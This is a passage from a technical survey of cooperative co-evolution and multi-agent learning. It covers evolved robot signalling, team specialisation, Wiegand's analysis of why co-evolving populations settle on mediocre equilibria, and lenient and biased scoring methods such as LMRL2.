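The same two factors affect whether robots come to share information. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put ten simulated robots into an arena 3 metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both sources give off red light, and a robot can tell them apart only when it is very close. For every 50 milliseconds, a robot gains a point at the food or loses one at the poison. Each robot can also switch on a blue light that the others can see. Using the light does not lower a robot's score, but only eight robots fit around the food, so a robot that attracts others may lose its place.

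Floreano and colleagues formed teams, which they called colonies, from either copies of one robot or unrelated robots. They selected either the best 20% of robots or all the robots from the best 20% of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, starting from random controllers. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with the blue lights disabled.

When selection acted on whole colonies of identical robots, two different signaling codes evolved. In 12 runs, the robots emitted blue light near the food, and robots approached blue light in all 12. In the other 8, they emitted it near the poison, and robots avoided blue light in 7 of the 8. Neither the signal nor the response is useful without the other, so they had to evolve together.

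The food code was better, averaging a score of about 260, compared with 197 for the poison code. One reason is that a robot can go on signalling while it feeds. But no run switched codes in the last 200 generations. If some robots started to light up near the food while the others still fled from blue light, the colony would do worse. The two codes are like the two equilibria in the climbing game, where the reward falls if only one agent changes its action.

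Signalling also improved the results when only one of the two conditions held, either with copies under individual selection or with unrelated robots under colony selection. Robots in these colonies signalled less often when they detected poison, 18% and 24% of the time respectively, compared with 82% in colonies of copies under colony selection. Because the inferior code of signalling poison was less firmly established, three runs with copies and one with unrelated robots later switched to the better code of signalling food.

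With unrelated robots and individual selection, the colonies did worse with lights than without them. The robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of 20 runs the others were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this began by accident. Early on, robots flashed at random, and since many of them gathered at the food, there was more blue light there. Approaching blue light therefore helped robots find food. Once robots did so, a robot could also benefit by flashing elsewhere to draw competitors away. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits this explanation.

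### Copies that take different roles

If copies of one controller cooperate more readily but different controllers allow specialisation, the ideal team might be copies that can behave differently. Bryant and Miikkulainen (2003), in *Neuroevolution for Adaptive Teams*, evolved such a team for a strategy game in which five Roman legions defend a province with three cities. The game lasts 200 turns, and on average one new barbarian warband appears each turn. The barbarians score 100 points per turn for each city they occupy and 1 point for every other cell they occupy.

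Without any legions, the barbarians would score about 400 points per turn on average. A legion in each city would prevent 300 of those points, leaving 25% of the damage. To do better, three legions must guard the cities while the other two hunt barbarians in the countryside. All five use the same neural network, which has no memory, so they can behave differently only if they sense different things.

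In all five runs of the experiment, the legions divided the work between occupying cities and pursuing barbarians. They usually began by rushing to the cities, then split up within a few turns, and those that settled in a city stayed for the rest of the game. Sometimes two cities hid the third from the legions' coarse sensors, and it stayed empty until a roaming legion happened to get a clear view of it and moved in. Damage averaged 9.96% of the maximum over all the test games and was 16.58% in the worst game.

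Copies of one controller failed in the predators' task but succeeded here, where the task does more to separate the agents. The legions start at random places, while the predators start next to each other. The legions also move one at a time and can't share a cell, so if two head for the same city, the first to arrive changes the situation for the second. The predators move simultaneously and can share a cell.

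Bryant and Miikkulainen see another advantage in identical agents, which is that any legion can replace any other, whereas a team of specialists that loses one member may have nobody else who can do its job. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing legions or comparing them with a heterogeneous team. In preliminary experiments, they found that adding a third activity, such as building roads, made the task much harder to learn.

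Robot football provides a rare comparison of homogeneous and heterogeneous teams on a much harder task. Luke's *Genetic Programming Produced Competitive Soccer Softbot Teams for RoboCup97* describes a team of eleven simulated players whose strategy evolved as computer programs. Each program had one part for moving and one for kicking. In the homogeneous version, all the players used the same program. A fully heterogeneous team would have needed eleven programs, too many for the time available, so Luke's group divided the players into six squads with one program each. In both versions, a candidate was a whole team, and its fitness was the goal difference in one match against another candidate.

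At first, many teams got stuck in what Luke calls "kiddie-soccer", in which everybody chases the ball and tries to kick it into the goal. Later, some players hung back to defend, and eventually the teams spread out over the field and passed to each other. Players with the same program could do this because it took into account each player's home position and nearby teammates. Some of the squad-based teams seemed to be developing separate programs for attack and defence, but they weren't good enough by the time the competition began. The best teams at that point were homogeneous, and the one that entered won its first two matches against hand-programmed teams.

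Luke believes the squads might have won eventually with more time to evolve, and says that six squads were too many. The final run took several months and the group couldn't repeat it, so he calls his observations anecdotal. They show how much the extra programs slow evolution when every test takes a long time, but not which kind of team is better in the long run.

### Letting evolution decide how many roles there are

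Agents in a team can all share one controller, each have a different one, or fall somewhere in between. Bongard (2000) let evolution determine the amount of variety within a group and tested this on two tasks. One task produced mixed groups and the other mainly uniform ones, so the right amount of variety seems to depend on the task.

*SwarmCoDe* (Wilhelm and Hughes, 2026) applies this idea to cooperative co-evolution. The simulated robots collect packages, and both their hardware and their behaviour evolve. The algorithm groups candidates into species by genetic similarity, and a candidate that isn't close enough to a typical member of any existing species founds a new one. Species can also merge or die out, so the designer doesn't have to set the number of species. Other genes determine which species a candidate works with and what share of the swarm is made up of its copies.

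A candidate's fitness is the score of the swarm it joins, but the algorithm cuts this to a quarter if the swarm does at least as well without the candidate. This is a variant of difference evaluation, a way of working out how much one agent contributed to a team's result.

In the simplest task, every package required a gripper, and the best swarm always had one species. When some packages required a suction cup instead, the best swarm always had two. In the third task, the packages near the base were heavy and those farther away were light. This created four roles, because each tool needed a large robot for the heavy packages and a small one for the light ones. The best swarms in this task had 4.8 species on average. Extra species carried no penalty in this experiment, and some runs kept several for the same role.

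Wilhelm and Hughes also ran a version with a fixed number of populations, from two to ten. It worked best with two populations on the two-role task and with four on the four-role task. SwarmCoDe did about as well as the best of these, even though the number was not set in advance. Its advantage was clearer when the task changed from two roles to four during a run. Its best swarms then went from about two types of robot towards four, and scored higher than any version with a fixed number.

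The choice of partners was especially important. Performance fell more when candidates worked with random species, instead of those their genes selected, than when Wilhelm and Hughes removed the check on each candidate's contribution or changed how the algorithm formed species.

Adding specialists isn't always worthwhile. When each distinct design added $500 to the cost of the swarm, tight budgets led to fewer designs than larger budgets did. The number of designs also doesn't have to grow with the number of robots. For a swarm of 200, the algorithm needed only 50 candidates, and in all five runs at that size the best swarm consisted of two designs, with about 100 copies of each.

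These were all two-dimensional simulated foraging tasks, and the hardware clearly separated the roles, since a robot with a gripper can't pick up a package that requires suction. The chasers and the blocker, however, have identical bodies and differ only in how they respond to the prey. Roles that differ only in behavior would be a harder test of whether the algorithm can find the right number of roles.

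## Why do populations settle for safe but mediocre teamwork?

Evolved teams often stop at an arrangement that works but isn't the best one available, as the robot colonies that kept signalling poison did. Wiegand showed that cooperative co-evolution can move away from the best team even with infinitely many candidates, each tested with every possible partner. So although small populations, too few trials or bad luck could explain such a result, removing all three isn't enough to prevent it.

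### A model without luck

Wiegand used a model from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread when the more successful ones leave more copies. Because its populations are infinitely large, the model tracks shares instead of individual candidates. In the climbing game, where agents A and B each choose one of three actions, it needs three ingredients:

- **x** = (x₀, x₁, x₂) holds the shares of B's population that play b0, b1 and b2.
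- **y** = (y₀, y₁, y₂) holds the shares of A's population that play a0, a1 and a2.
- *R* is the table of joint rewards, in which *r*ᵢⱼ is the reward when B plays bᵢ and A plays aⱼ.

The fitness of an action is its average reward over the whole of the other population. For B's actions this is

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₀y₀ + *r*ᵢ₁y₁ + *r*ᵢ₂y₂, or **u** = *R***y** for short.

For A's actions it is **w** = *R*ᵀ**x**, where *R*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. One table serves both agents because they always receive the same reward. The shares in the next generation are

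x′ᵢ = xᵢ × *u*ᵢ / *m* and y′ⱼ = yⱼ × *w*ⱼ / *m*

where *m* is the average reward over all pairs of candidates. If an action's fitness is 10% above average, its share grows by 10%.

The model has no mutation or crossover, and both populations change at the same time, as in the parallel version of the algorithm. Real algorithms rarely test a candidate with every partner. But a candidate that is tested with one random partner gets the same fitness on average, so the equations also describe the expected outcome of that faster method.

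The update only works if all rewards are positive, so Wiegand adds 1 minus the lowest reward to every entry. In the climbing game, this means adding 31. The best reward rises from 11 to 42, the lesser equilibrium's reward from 7 to 38, and the worst reward from −30 to 1. A larger constant would slow selection but wouldn't change which combinations are equilibria.

### The climbing game, generation by generation

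Suppose each action starts with a third of its population. Before the constant is added, b0 earns −6.33 on average, b1 earns −5.67 and b2 earns 1.67. In A's population, a0 earns −6.33, a1 earns −7.67 and a2 earns 3.67, so a2 and b2 are well ahead. Adding the constant gives b2 a fitness of 32.67, compared with a population average of 27.56, so its share rises from 33.3% to 39.5% in one generation. The shares of b0 and b1 fall to 29.8% and 30.6%.

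Repeating the calculation gives the following shares. The rewards in the last column are the original ones, without the constant.

| Generation | b0 | b1 | b2 | a0 | a1 | a2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | −3.4 |
| 5 | 18% | 23% | 58% | 15% | 13% | 72% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 9% | 23% | 69% | 4% | 5% | 91% | 4.1 |
| About 110 | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0% | Under 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 5.8 |
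| Final state | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7 |

By generation 10, nearly all of A's candidates play a2. With that partner, b1 earns 6 and b2 earns 5, so B's population slowly switches to b1. With b1, a1 earns 7 and a2 earns 6, but with b2, a1 earns nothing and a2 earns 5. This makes a1 the better choice once more than five-sixths of B's population plays b1, which happens around generation 110. Between generations 400 and 500, a1 overtakes a2, and both populations then approach the equilibrium worth 7.

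In an infinite population, a share can shrink but never reach zero. A real population of 100 would probably have lost a1 long before generation 110. Without a mutation to bring it back, the team would be stuck at 6.

The reward of 11 requires a0 and b0 together, and each does badly until the other is common. At the start, a third of a0's partners play b1, and the team loses 30 points each time, so a0 declines. That makes b0 less useful too. Once the populations have settled on a1 and b1, change is even harder, because more than 47% of A's candidates would have to switch to a0 before b0 scored better than b1, and selection removes the few that switch.

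The state worth 11 would last if the populations reached it. They do reach it if 80% of each population starts with a0 or b0 and the other two actions share the rest equally. An even start is outside the range of starting points that lead there.

### Where populations come to rest

A state in which everybody plays the same pair of actions lasts if any few newcomers playing other actions die out. While newcomers are rare, each newcomer's share is multiplied in every generation by its fitness with the established partner, divided by the established pair's fitness. With a1 and b1 established, this factor is 1/38 for a0 and for b0, 31/38 for b2 and 37/38 for a2. All are below 1, so every newcomer dies out. With a2 and b1 established, a state worth 6, the factor for a1 is 38/37, so a1 spreads and the state does not last.

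Wiegand proved the general rule that a state in which both populations are uniform is stable if it is a Nash equilibrium and no other reward in its row or column equals its own. This applies to lesser equilibria as well as the best one. With *n* actions on each side, there can be up to *n* such states, and the starting shares determine which one the populations reach.

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm doesn't have this problem under the same assumptions. Its candidates would be complete pairs of actions, and the pair a0 and b0 would have a fitness of 42 in every generation. No other pair does as well, so this one would spread until it took over the population. The cooperative algorithm splits the pair up after every trial and scores a0 by its results with whichever partners are common, most of which work poorly with it.

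### The pull towards partners that fit anybody

Wiegand describes relative overgeneralization as a pull towards regions where many strategies perform well with the current partners. In the climbing game, the pull is towards a2 and b2 rather than directly towards the payoff of 7, because a1 does even worse than a0 with an even mix of partners. But from a2 and b2, the only improvements that selection can follow lead to 7.

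To vary the strength of this pull, Wiegand built functions with two peaks. One population evolves the input *p* and the other evolves *q*, each a whole number from 1 to 8. The joint reward is

*f*(*p*, *q*) = the larger of 100 − *s*[(8 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)²] and 75 − [(1 − *p*)² + (8 − *q*)²]

The best team has *p* = 8 and *q* = 1 and scores 100. The lower peak, at *p* = 1 and *q* = 8, scores 75. The number *s* sets how quickly the score falls away from the higher peak. The higher peak covers 43.75% of the 64 possible combinations when *s* is 2, but only 4.69% (three combinations) when *s* is 64.

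A candidate with *p* = 8 can be half of the best team. Its average score over all eight values of *q* is 68 when *s* is 2 but about 30 when *s* is 64. A candidate with *p* = 1, which belongs to the lower peak, averages 57.5 in both cases. Raising *s* from 2 to 64 narrows the higher peak and so reverses the ranking of these two candidates, although the best team still scores 100.

Wiegand tried six values of *s* from 2 to 64 and ran the model from 5,000 random starting mixtures for each. Every run ended on one of the two peaks. As the higher peak narrowed, the share of starts that reached it fell, even though it stayed 25 points above the other. The runs had no noise, and the scores measured exactly how well each candidate did with its current partners, but this was the wrong information for finding the best pair.

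Finite populations behave in the same way. Wiegand set the peak heights at 150 and 140 and gave each of the two populations 100 candidates. Each candidate's fitness was its average result with all the candidates in the other population. He ran the algorithm 50 times for each of eight widths of the higher peak, with 100,000 evaluations per run. More runs ended on the lower peak as the higher one narrowed, and at the narrowest width all of them did. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm with 200 candidates found better solutions at every width, and its performance fell much less as the peak narrowed.

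Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2004), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, describe populations as attracted to Nash equilibria whose actions earn high rewards across many pairings. These equilibria need not include the best one. The later paper *Novelty Driven Cooperative Coevolution* also highlights premature convergence to stable states as a difficulty of these algorithms.

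The model's result depends on how the algorithm calculates fitness, which here is the average reward over all partners. A low average may be due to poor partners, so *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008) adds lenient agents, which ignore some low rewards, to the model. *Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2010) uses an extended model to show that the algorithms reach the best solution if they have suitable settings and enough resources. Wiegand's analysis therefore doesn't show that every version of the method fails.

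### When selection has no differences to work with

Relative overgeneralization pushes selection in a clear but wrong direction. Loss of gradient leaves selection without a direction, because the members of the other population no longer reveal differences between candidates. In Wiegand's example from competition, a small child plays chess against a grandmaster and learns only who won. She loses every game, so she can't tell from the results which of her ideas was better.

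Cooperating populations usually settle for mediocre teamwork because one becomes nearly uniform before the other has finished searching. For example, if all of B's candidates play b2, a0 and a1 both earn 0, so selection doesn't favor one over the other. More generally, the population that is still searching can only find the best match for the partner it is left with.

Wiegand came across this effect on a function with a single peak of 100 in the middle of an 8 by 8 grid. Without crossover or mutation, every starting mixture led to the peak. When he added crossover to the model, fewer did:

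| Crossover rate | Starts that reached the peak |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 84.8% |
| 60% | 75.9% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

The other starts ended on three neighbouring points worth 99 or 98. The loss was small, but a second peak could not have caused it, because there wasn't one. His explanation is that crossover makes populations uniform sooner, and that their different starting mixtures make one settle before the other. To test this, he gave both populations the same starting mixture. Neither then settled before the other, although some runs still missed the peak. Mutation didn't divert the populations in this way. It kept some variety in both, so they ended as a mixture around the peak.

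He then went back to the two-peak functions and narrowed the higher peak more in one direction than in the other, so that one population had a harder task. At the end of each run, he compared how much fitness varied within the two populations. The more lopsided the peak, the more often one population had kept much more variation than the other. The cooperative algorithm also fell further behind the ordinary one than it had on the symmetrical peaks. Unequal variation and poor results went together, but because he measured variation only in the final generation, we can't tell which came first.

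A third failure is what Wiegand calls mediocre objective stasis. The candidates keep adapting to one another, but their results stop improving by any outside measure. This mainly affects competition, where two sides can cycle through strategies that exploit each other's latest weakness. Wiegand considers it unlikely, if not impossible, when partners share a reward, because the reward that drives selection also measures progress.

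The other failures are still hard to notice. In the climbing game, the average reward rises from −3.4 to 7 while the populations move away from the optimum of 11. Someone watching only this average would see steady improvement and then a plateau, just as in a successful search.

### A trap with no way out

In the two-peak functions, some starting mixtures still lead to the best team. On TRAP, where the simple cooperative algorithm nearly always fails, almost no starting point does. For a string of *n* bits,

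TRAP(z) = (*n* + 1) × (z₁ × z₂ × … × z*ₙ*) + *n* − (number of 1s in z)

The product is 1 if every bit is 1, and otherwise 0. A string of all 0s therefore scores *n*. Each 1 lowers the score by one point, unless every bit is 1, in which case the first term raises the score to *n* + 1, the maximum.

The theorem assumes one candidate per population and at least four pieces of equal length, each at least two bits long. Wiegand proved that the algorithm then fails to find the best string with probability 1 − 2^(−Ω(*n*)). Here Ω(*n*) is a quantity that grows at least in proportion to *n*, so the chance of success shrinks exponentially as the string gets longer.

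Suppose a string of 16 bits has four pieces, and the random start is 1111 1111 0110 1011. It contains thirteen 1s and scores 3. If the third population tries 1111, the string has fifteen 1s and the score falls to 1. If the fourth population tries 1111 instead, the score falls to 2. The algorithm rejects both changes. Making them together would raise the score to 17, but the populations never do that. Whenever two or more pieces are incomplete, completing one of them lowers the score, so the algorithm rejects the change and the number of incomplete pieces never falls.

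The rest of the proof shows that the algorithm almost always starts with at least two incomplete pieces. A random four-bit piece has a 1 in 16 chance of being 1111, so the chance that at least three of the four pieces are complete at the start is 61 in 65,536, or less than 0.1%. With four pieces of eight bits each, it is about one in four million. Even if three pieces start complete, the algorithm may fail, because the populations with complete pieces can gain points by dropping 1s before the last piece is finished.

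Wiegand proved the same result for the parallel version of the algorithm. Two populations may try the right change in the same round, but each tests its change with the other's old candidate and rejects it. He also argues that larger populations and more partners wouldn't help much, because strings of 0s would quickly take over and keeping even one complete piece by chance would require an enormous population.

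TRAP is also very hard for ordinary evolution. From a string of all 0s, the simple algorithm has to flip every bit at once, which is possible but takes extremely long if the string is long. The two algorithms therefore differ little in practice on TRAP. The difference matters when a problem consists of many short traps. Ordinary evolution can solve these in a reasonable time because only a few bits have to flip together, but the cooperative algorithm still fails if the bits of any one trap belong to different populations.

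Wiegand also gives an example that ordinary evolution solves easily, a 16-bit problem split between two populations of eight bits each. Progress in one half raises the score only if the other half makes progress too. The cooperative algorithm never found the best string in 50 trials of 100,000 evaluations each, more than enough to check all 65,536 strings in turn. Ordinary evolution needed about 208 evaluations on average. The exact function is uncertain because the formula he prints doesn't fit all the scores he reports.

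### Robust partners

These results count against cooperative co-evolution if the goal is the best possible team. Wiegand points out that designers of robot teams may not have that goal. A robot's motor can fail, or a partner can behave in ways its teammates don't expect. A team that does well only when every member does exactly the right thing may then be worse than one with a lower top score.

He illustrates this with the function that has peaks of 100 and 75, setting *s* to 32. If one partner is off by a single step, the score drops from 100 to 68 for the team on the higher peak, but only from 75 to 74 for the team on the lower one. If the partner is off by two steps, the scores drop to 1 and 71. The lower peak is therefore the better choice on average if the partner makes the two-step error more than about 26% of the time.

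Wiegand and Potter, in *Robustness in Cooperative Coevolution*, developed this into a more positive account of the method. In their experience, cooperative co-evolution works quite well for teams of agents, despite doubts about its use for optimising functions. They attribute this partly to its tendency to find members that perform well, though not necessarily optimally, even when their teammates change. Their theoretical model and a simple experiment supported the idea, and they call these results first steps towards seeing the algorithms as optimisers of robustness.

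The second-best equilibrium isn't always robust, though. Suppose that in the climbing game B errs in a share *e* of the rounds, picking one of its other two actions at random. The team then earns 11 − 26*e* on average at the best equilibrium and 7 − 22*e* at the lesser one, so the lesser one never earns more, however often B errs. The robust choice for A is a2. If B means to play b1, that pair earns 6 − 3.5*e*, which beats the best equilibrium once B errs in more than about 22% of rounds. Selection favours a2 at first, but as B's population becomes more predictable, A's population shifts to the lesser equilibrium, which is less safe but earns up to one point more.

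## Does a more forgiving way of scoring partners lead to the best teamwork?

In the climbing game, a0 dies out because its fitness is an average over all partners, and it scores poorly with most of them. A more forgiving rule tests each candidate with several partners and counts only the best result. This often leads populations to the best team, but it takes more trials, and a lucky result can make a candidate look better than it is.

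### The best of several partners

Suppose B's population has equal shares of b0, b1 and b2, and each of A's candidates meets *N* partners drawn at random. The table shows the expected best reward for each action.

| Partners | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.3 | −7.7 | **3.7** |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | **5.0** |
| 3 | **6.6** | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| 5 | **9.4** | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Every possible partner | **11** | 7 | 6 |

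With one partner, the expected best reward is the average reward, so a2 leads. With three, a0 leads because it has a 70% chance of meeting b0 at least once, and if it does, its bad results with b1 don't count against it.

These numbers come from a formula for the expected maximum. For each reward *r* that an action can earn, let *P*(*r*) be the share of partners with which it earns *r* or less, and *Q*(*r*) the share with which it earns less than *r*. The best of *N* results is at most *r* only if all *N* are, which has probability *P*(*r*)^*N*. The action's fitness is therefore

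*u* = the sum over all *r* of *r* × [*P*(*r*)^*N* − *Q*(*r*)^*N*]

For a0 with three partners, this gives 11 × [1 − (2/3)³] + 0 × [(2/3)³ − (1/3)³] − 30 × (1/3)³ = 6.63.

Panait, Wiegand and Luke built this kind of scoring into the infinite-population model in *A Visual Demonstration of Convergence Properties of Cooperative Coevolution* (2004). In the climbing game, it changes the outcome even with two partners. From an even start, a2 is still ahead at first, but a1 does so badly that it soon becomes rare. b0 loses 30 points when paired with a1, so once a1 is rare, b0 takes the lead in B's population. This makes a0 more useful, and the populations end up with the reward of 11 instead of 7.

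A bad starting point, such as one where nearly all of A's candidates play a1, can still prevent this. If the rest play a0, b0 outscores b1 only when a0's share exceeds about 47% with one partner, 36% with five and 21% with ten. If a0's share is only 1%, it takes 232 partners for b0 to outscore b1. Panait, Wiegand and Luke likewise found that a larger *N* makes the best outcome more likely but doesn't help much from some starting populations.

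### What the proofs guarantee

If every candidate could be paired with every possible partner, the starting point wouldn't matter. The best rewards for A's actions would be 11, 7 and 6, however common each partner was. Selection would favour a0 in every generation, as it would in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

Real algorithms can only sample partners. In *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, Panait and colleagues proved a weaker result for this case. For any failure rate above zero, some number of partners keeps the risk of missing the best team below that rate. The model has no randomness once it is running, so the risk comes from the starting mixture. Panait's *Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* reaches the same general conclusion. Both results are for two populations. Vo and Luke (2009) extended the proof to any number of populations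 in *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*.

The proofs assume there is only one best team. The penalty game has two, and scoring by the maximum gives both the same score, so the agents may still aim for different ones.

They also assume infinite populations. If a population of 32 loses its last b0, testing a0 with more partners won't show its value until mutation brings b0 back.

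The guarantee explains why forgiving scores help, but on some problems it requires too many partners to be practical. In the 16-bit TRAP function with four pieces, the value of a candidate 1111 appears only when the other three pieces are also 1111. With random partners, this happens once in 4,096 trials on average, so a 90% chance of it happening at least once takes about 9,400 trials per candidate. Testing all 65,536 strings would take only about seven times as many trials and would find the best partners for every candidate.

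### Adding the ideal partner to the score

Instead of waiting for a candidate to meet a good partner, a designer can estimate how well it would do with its ideal one. Biased co-evolution adds this estimate to the fitness:

fitness = (1 − δ) × result with actual partners + δ × result with the ideal partner

The bias weight δ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the method is ordinary cooperative co-evolution. At 1, each population searches independently of the others for the candidate with the most potential.

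Panait, Wiegand and Luke tested the idea in *Improving Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors* (2003). They changed the weight on a schedule during each run and did 100 runs per setting. In one version of the climbing game, each candidate was a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities for choosing the three actions. Ordinary co-evolution found the best solution in 15–21% of these runs, and biased co-evolution found it in 97–100%.

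When each candidate always played the same action, ordinary co-evolution already succeeded every time, probably because a population can easily hold all three actions at once. This doesn't contradict the infinite-population model, where fitness is an average over all partners. On a game called Two Peaks, runs with mixed strategies never succeeded, even with the bias. The bias therefore made a large difference in one of the three cases.

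The weight δ is also hard to set because the right value depends on the best reward, which may not be known yet. With an even mix of partners in the climbing game, a0 overtakes a2 when δ exceeds 0.67. If the best reward were 22 instead of 11, the threshold would be 0.28.

Panait and colleagues measured this problem in a sensitivity analysis, using functions with a broad lower peak and a narrow higher one, two populations of 32 candidates, and 250 runs per setting. To isolate the effect of the weight, δ, they gave the algorithm each candidate's true ideal partner, which is rarely known in practice. When they varied the height of the better peak, fewer than 10% of runs reached it at low weights and more than 90% at high weights. In between, a small change in the weight could shift the success rate by 70 to 80 percentage points, and the weight at which this jump occurred depended on the peak's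 height. Larger populations and additional partners didn't remove the jump.

They suspected the cause was adding the two scores together, because a very high ideal reward can then outweigh any number of bad results. Their alternative keeps the scores separate and chooses one at random each time selection compares two candidates. The weight determines how often each score is used. Only the order of the candidates matters, so a0's win over a2 on potential counts the same whether the best reward is 11 or 22. With this method, the success rate changed gradually instead of jumping.

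This makes the weight easier to set but leaves the harder problem of estimating the ideal partner. In the worst case, finding it requires searching every possible partner, which is the work co-evolution was supposed to avoid. If the estimate is wrong, a high weight can also pull the population towards teams that don't exist.

### Forgiving at first, stricter later

Counting only the best of several results is a form of lenience, since it ignores the low ones. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) argue in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* that agents should be more lenient early in the search than later.

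Trying a candidate with more partners may reveal more about it early on, while the other population is varied. Once most of that population's members are alike, ten trials reveal little more than two trials would. By then it may also be too late for lenience to help. When Panait and colleagues drew partners from a narrow range around the lower of two peaks, even the best of 20 results gave no indication of the higher peak.

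They tested this on a game in which two agents each choose a number from 0 to 64, in 1,024 steps. The joint reward is

*f*(x, y) = the larger of 950 − 500[((x − 16)/64)² + ((y − 16)/64)²] and 1050 − 9600[((x − 48)/64)² + ((y − 48)/64)²]

The lower peak, worth 950, is broad, and the higher one, worth 1,050, is narrow. If one agent is off by 4, the team loses about 2 points on the lower peak but 37.5 on the higher one.

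Each agent had a population of 32 actions. One partner was always the best action from the other population's previous generation, and tournaments chose the rest. Every method had the same budget of 17,600 evaluations, so methods that used more partners ran for fewer generations. The lenient schedule used ten partners for the first five generations and two after that. The table shows the mean score of the best final pair over 250 runs and the approximate number of generations the budget allowed.

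| Partners per candidate | Generations | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 960 |
| 2 | 275 | 989 |
| 5 | 110 | 1,031 |
| 9 | 61 | 1,042 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,042 |
| 10 at first, then 2 | 255 | 1,047 |

The lenient schedule did significantly better than every fixed number of partners from one to ten. If every run had ended exactly on one of the peaks, a mean of 960 would imply that about 10% of runs reached the higher peak, and a mean of 1,047 that about 97% did. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more partners. The schedule added a few more points and allowed over four times as many generations as using ten partners throughout.

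The schedule made less difference on four other test functions. It was significantly better than every fixed number on two of them, and better than all but one on a third. But the maximum on each of these functions was 1,000, and runs with even a single partner averaged more than 999.8, so there was little room to improve. On the fourth, Rastrigin's function, 1,000 runs per setting showed no significant difference. Panait and colleagues call their schedule "trivial" and ad hoc, and they didn't test others. The experiment shows that early lenience can help when a broad peak hides a better one, but it doesn't show how to choose a schedule for a new problem.

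### When a high reward is only luck

Lenience works because a low reward may be the partner's fault. But if rewards also vary by chance, an agent may get a high reward through luck. In a partly noisy version of the climbing game, the pair a1 and b1 pays either 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always paying 7. Its average is still 7, so a0 and b0 remain the best choice, but a1 and b1 can now produce the highest reward in the table, 14.

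More partners can then make the ranking worse. With an even mix of partners and a new random draw in every trial, a0 has the higher expected maximum with up to seven partners, but a1 overtakes it with eight. In the original game, adding partners took more time but never made the ranking worse. Here the designer has to use enough partners to find b0 but not so many that getting a 14 by chance becomes likely.

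Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, measured how much noise matters. They studied pairs of single agents rather than populations, and each agent used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value and adjusts it after each reward. Their results are still relevant to co-evolution because Panait, Tuyls and Luke found that performance depends mainly on how lenient the learners are, and hardly on whether they use co-evolution or Q-learning.

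Ordinary Q-learning uses every reward. An older method, distributed Q-learning, is always optimistic and only raises its estimates. Wei and Luke's method, LMRL2, starts lenient and gradually becomes stricter. The table shows how many of 10,000 runs found the best pair in three versions of the climbing game. In the fully noisy version, each pair gives one of two rewards, with the same average as in the original game.

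| Method | No noise | Partly noisy | Fully noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| LMRL2 | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

Learners that are always optimistic succeed in every run without noise but fail in most runs with it. LMRL2 and SOoN, which both move between optimistic and average estimates, do well in all three versions. SOoN succeeded 10,000, 9,995 and 8,723 times.

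LMRL2 gives each action a temperature *T*, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% whenever the agent chooses that action. If a reward is at least as high as the current estimate, the agent always uses it, and the new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the reward. If the reward is lower, the agent uses it only with probability

1 − e^(−1/(θ*T*))

where θ controls how long the lenience lasts. For the fully noisy game, Wei and Luke set θ to 10. An agent then uses a low reward 0.2% of the time at first, 26% of the time after choosing the action 1,000 times, and 97% of the time after 1,500.

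Each action cools separately, so an agent can become strict about one action while it is still lenient about another. This helped in one run of the fully noisy game with an earlier version of the method, by Panait, Sullivan and Luke. Both agents first came to value a1 and b1 at about 14. As they kept choosing these actions, they became stricter about them and lowered their estimates towards the true average of 7, which led them to try other actions. They were still lenient about a0 and b0, so the occasional high reward from that pair counted for more than the many penalties, and both agents settled on it. The earlier version found the best pair in 93.5% of runs.

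The right amount of lenience depends on how noisy the rewards are. Wei and Luke tuned every method separately for each game, and the best value of LMRL2's lenience setting, θ, was 10 million without noise, 1,000 with partial noise and 10 with full noise. An agent has to choose an action about 1,200 times before it uses half of its low rewards when θ is 10, and about 3,900 times when θ is 10 million. A designer who doesn't know whether rewards are noisy has to find the right setting by trial and error.

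Agents can also find the best pair and then abandon it. If A is no longer lenient when it plays a0 and B happens to try b1, A's estimate of a0 falls sharply. A few of these accidents can make both agents switch permanently to a worse pair. LMRL2 reduces this risk by ending random exploration once the average temperature falls below 2, although the two agents may reach that point at different times.

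Lenient scoring is therefore appropriate when a partner's mistakes are temporary. If B keeps erring in more than about 22% of rounds, the cautious a2 is the better choice, but scoring by the maximum would still favour a0. A designer who wants the robust behaviour that Wiegand and Potter value would do better to score by the average, which takes a partner's errors into account.

Later work applied lenience to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks estimate the value of actions. In *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents had to transport objects together, in some cases for noisy rewards. Lenient agents were more likely to find the best behaviour than "hysteretic" agents, which learn from low rewards but give them less weight. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018) warn that solving one coordination problem often leaves agents vulnerable to another, citing hysteretic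 learning with noisy rewards as an example.

### Keeping a few useful partners

A forgiving score takes a lot of computation if each candidate has to be tested with many partners. With two populations of 100 candidates, testing every pair takes 10,000 trials per generation. But most of these trials don't affect a score that counts only a candidate's best result.

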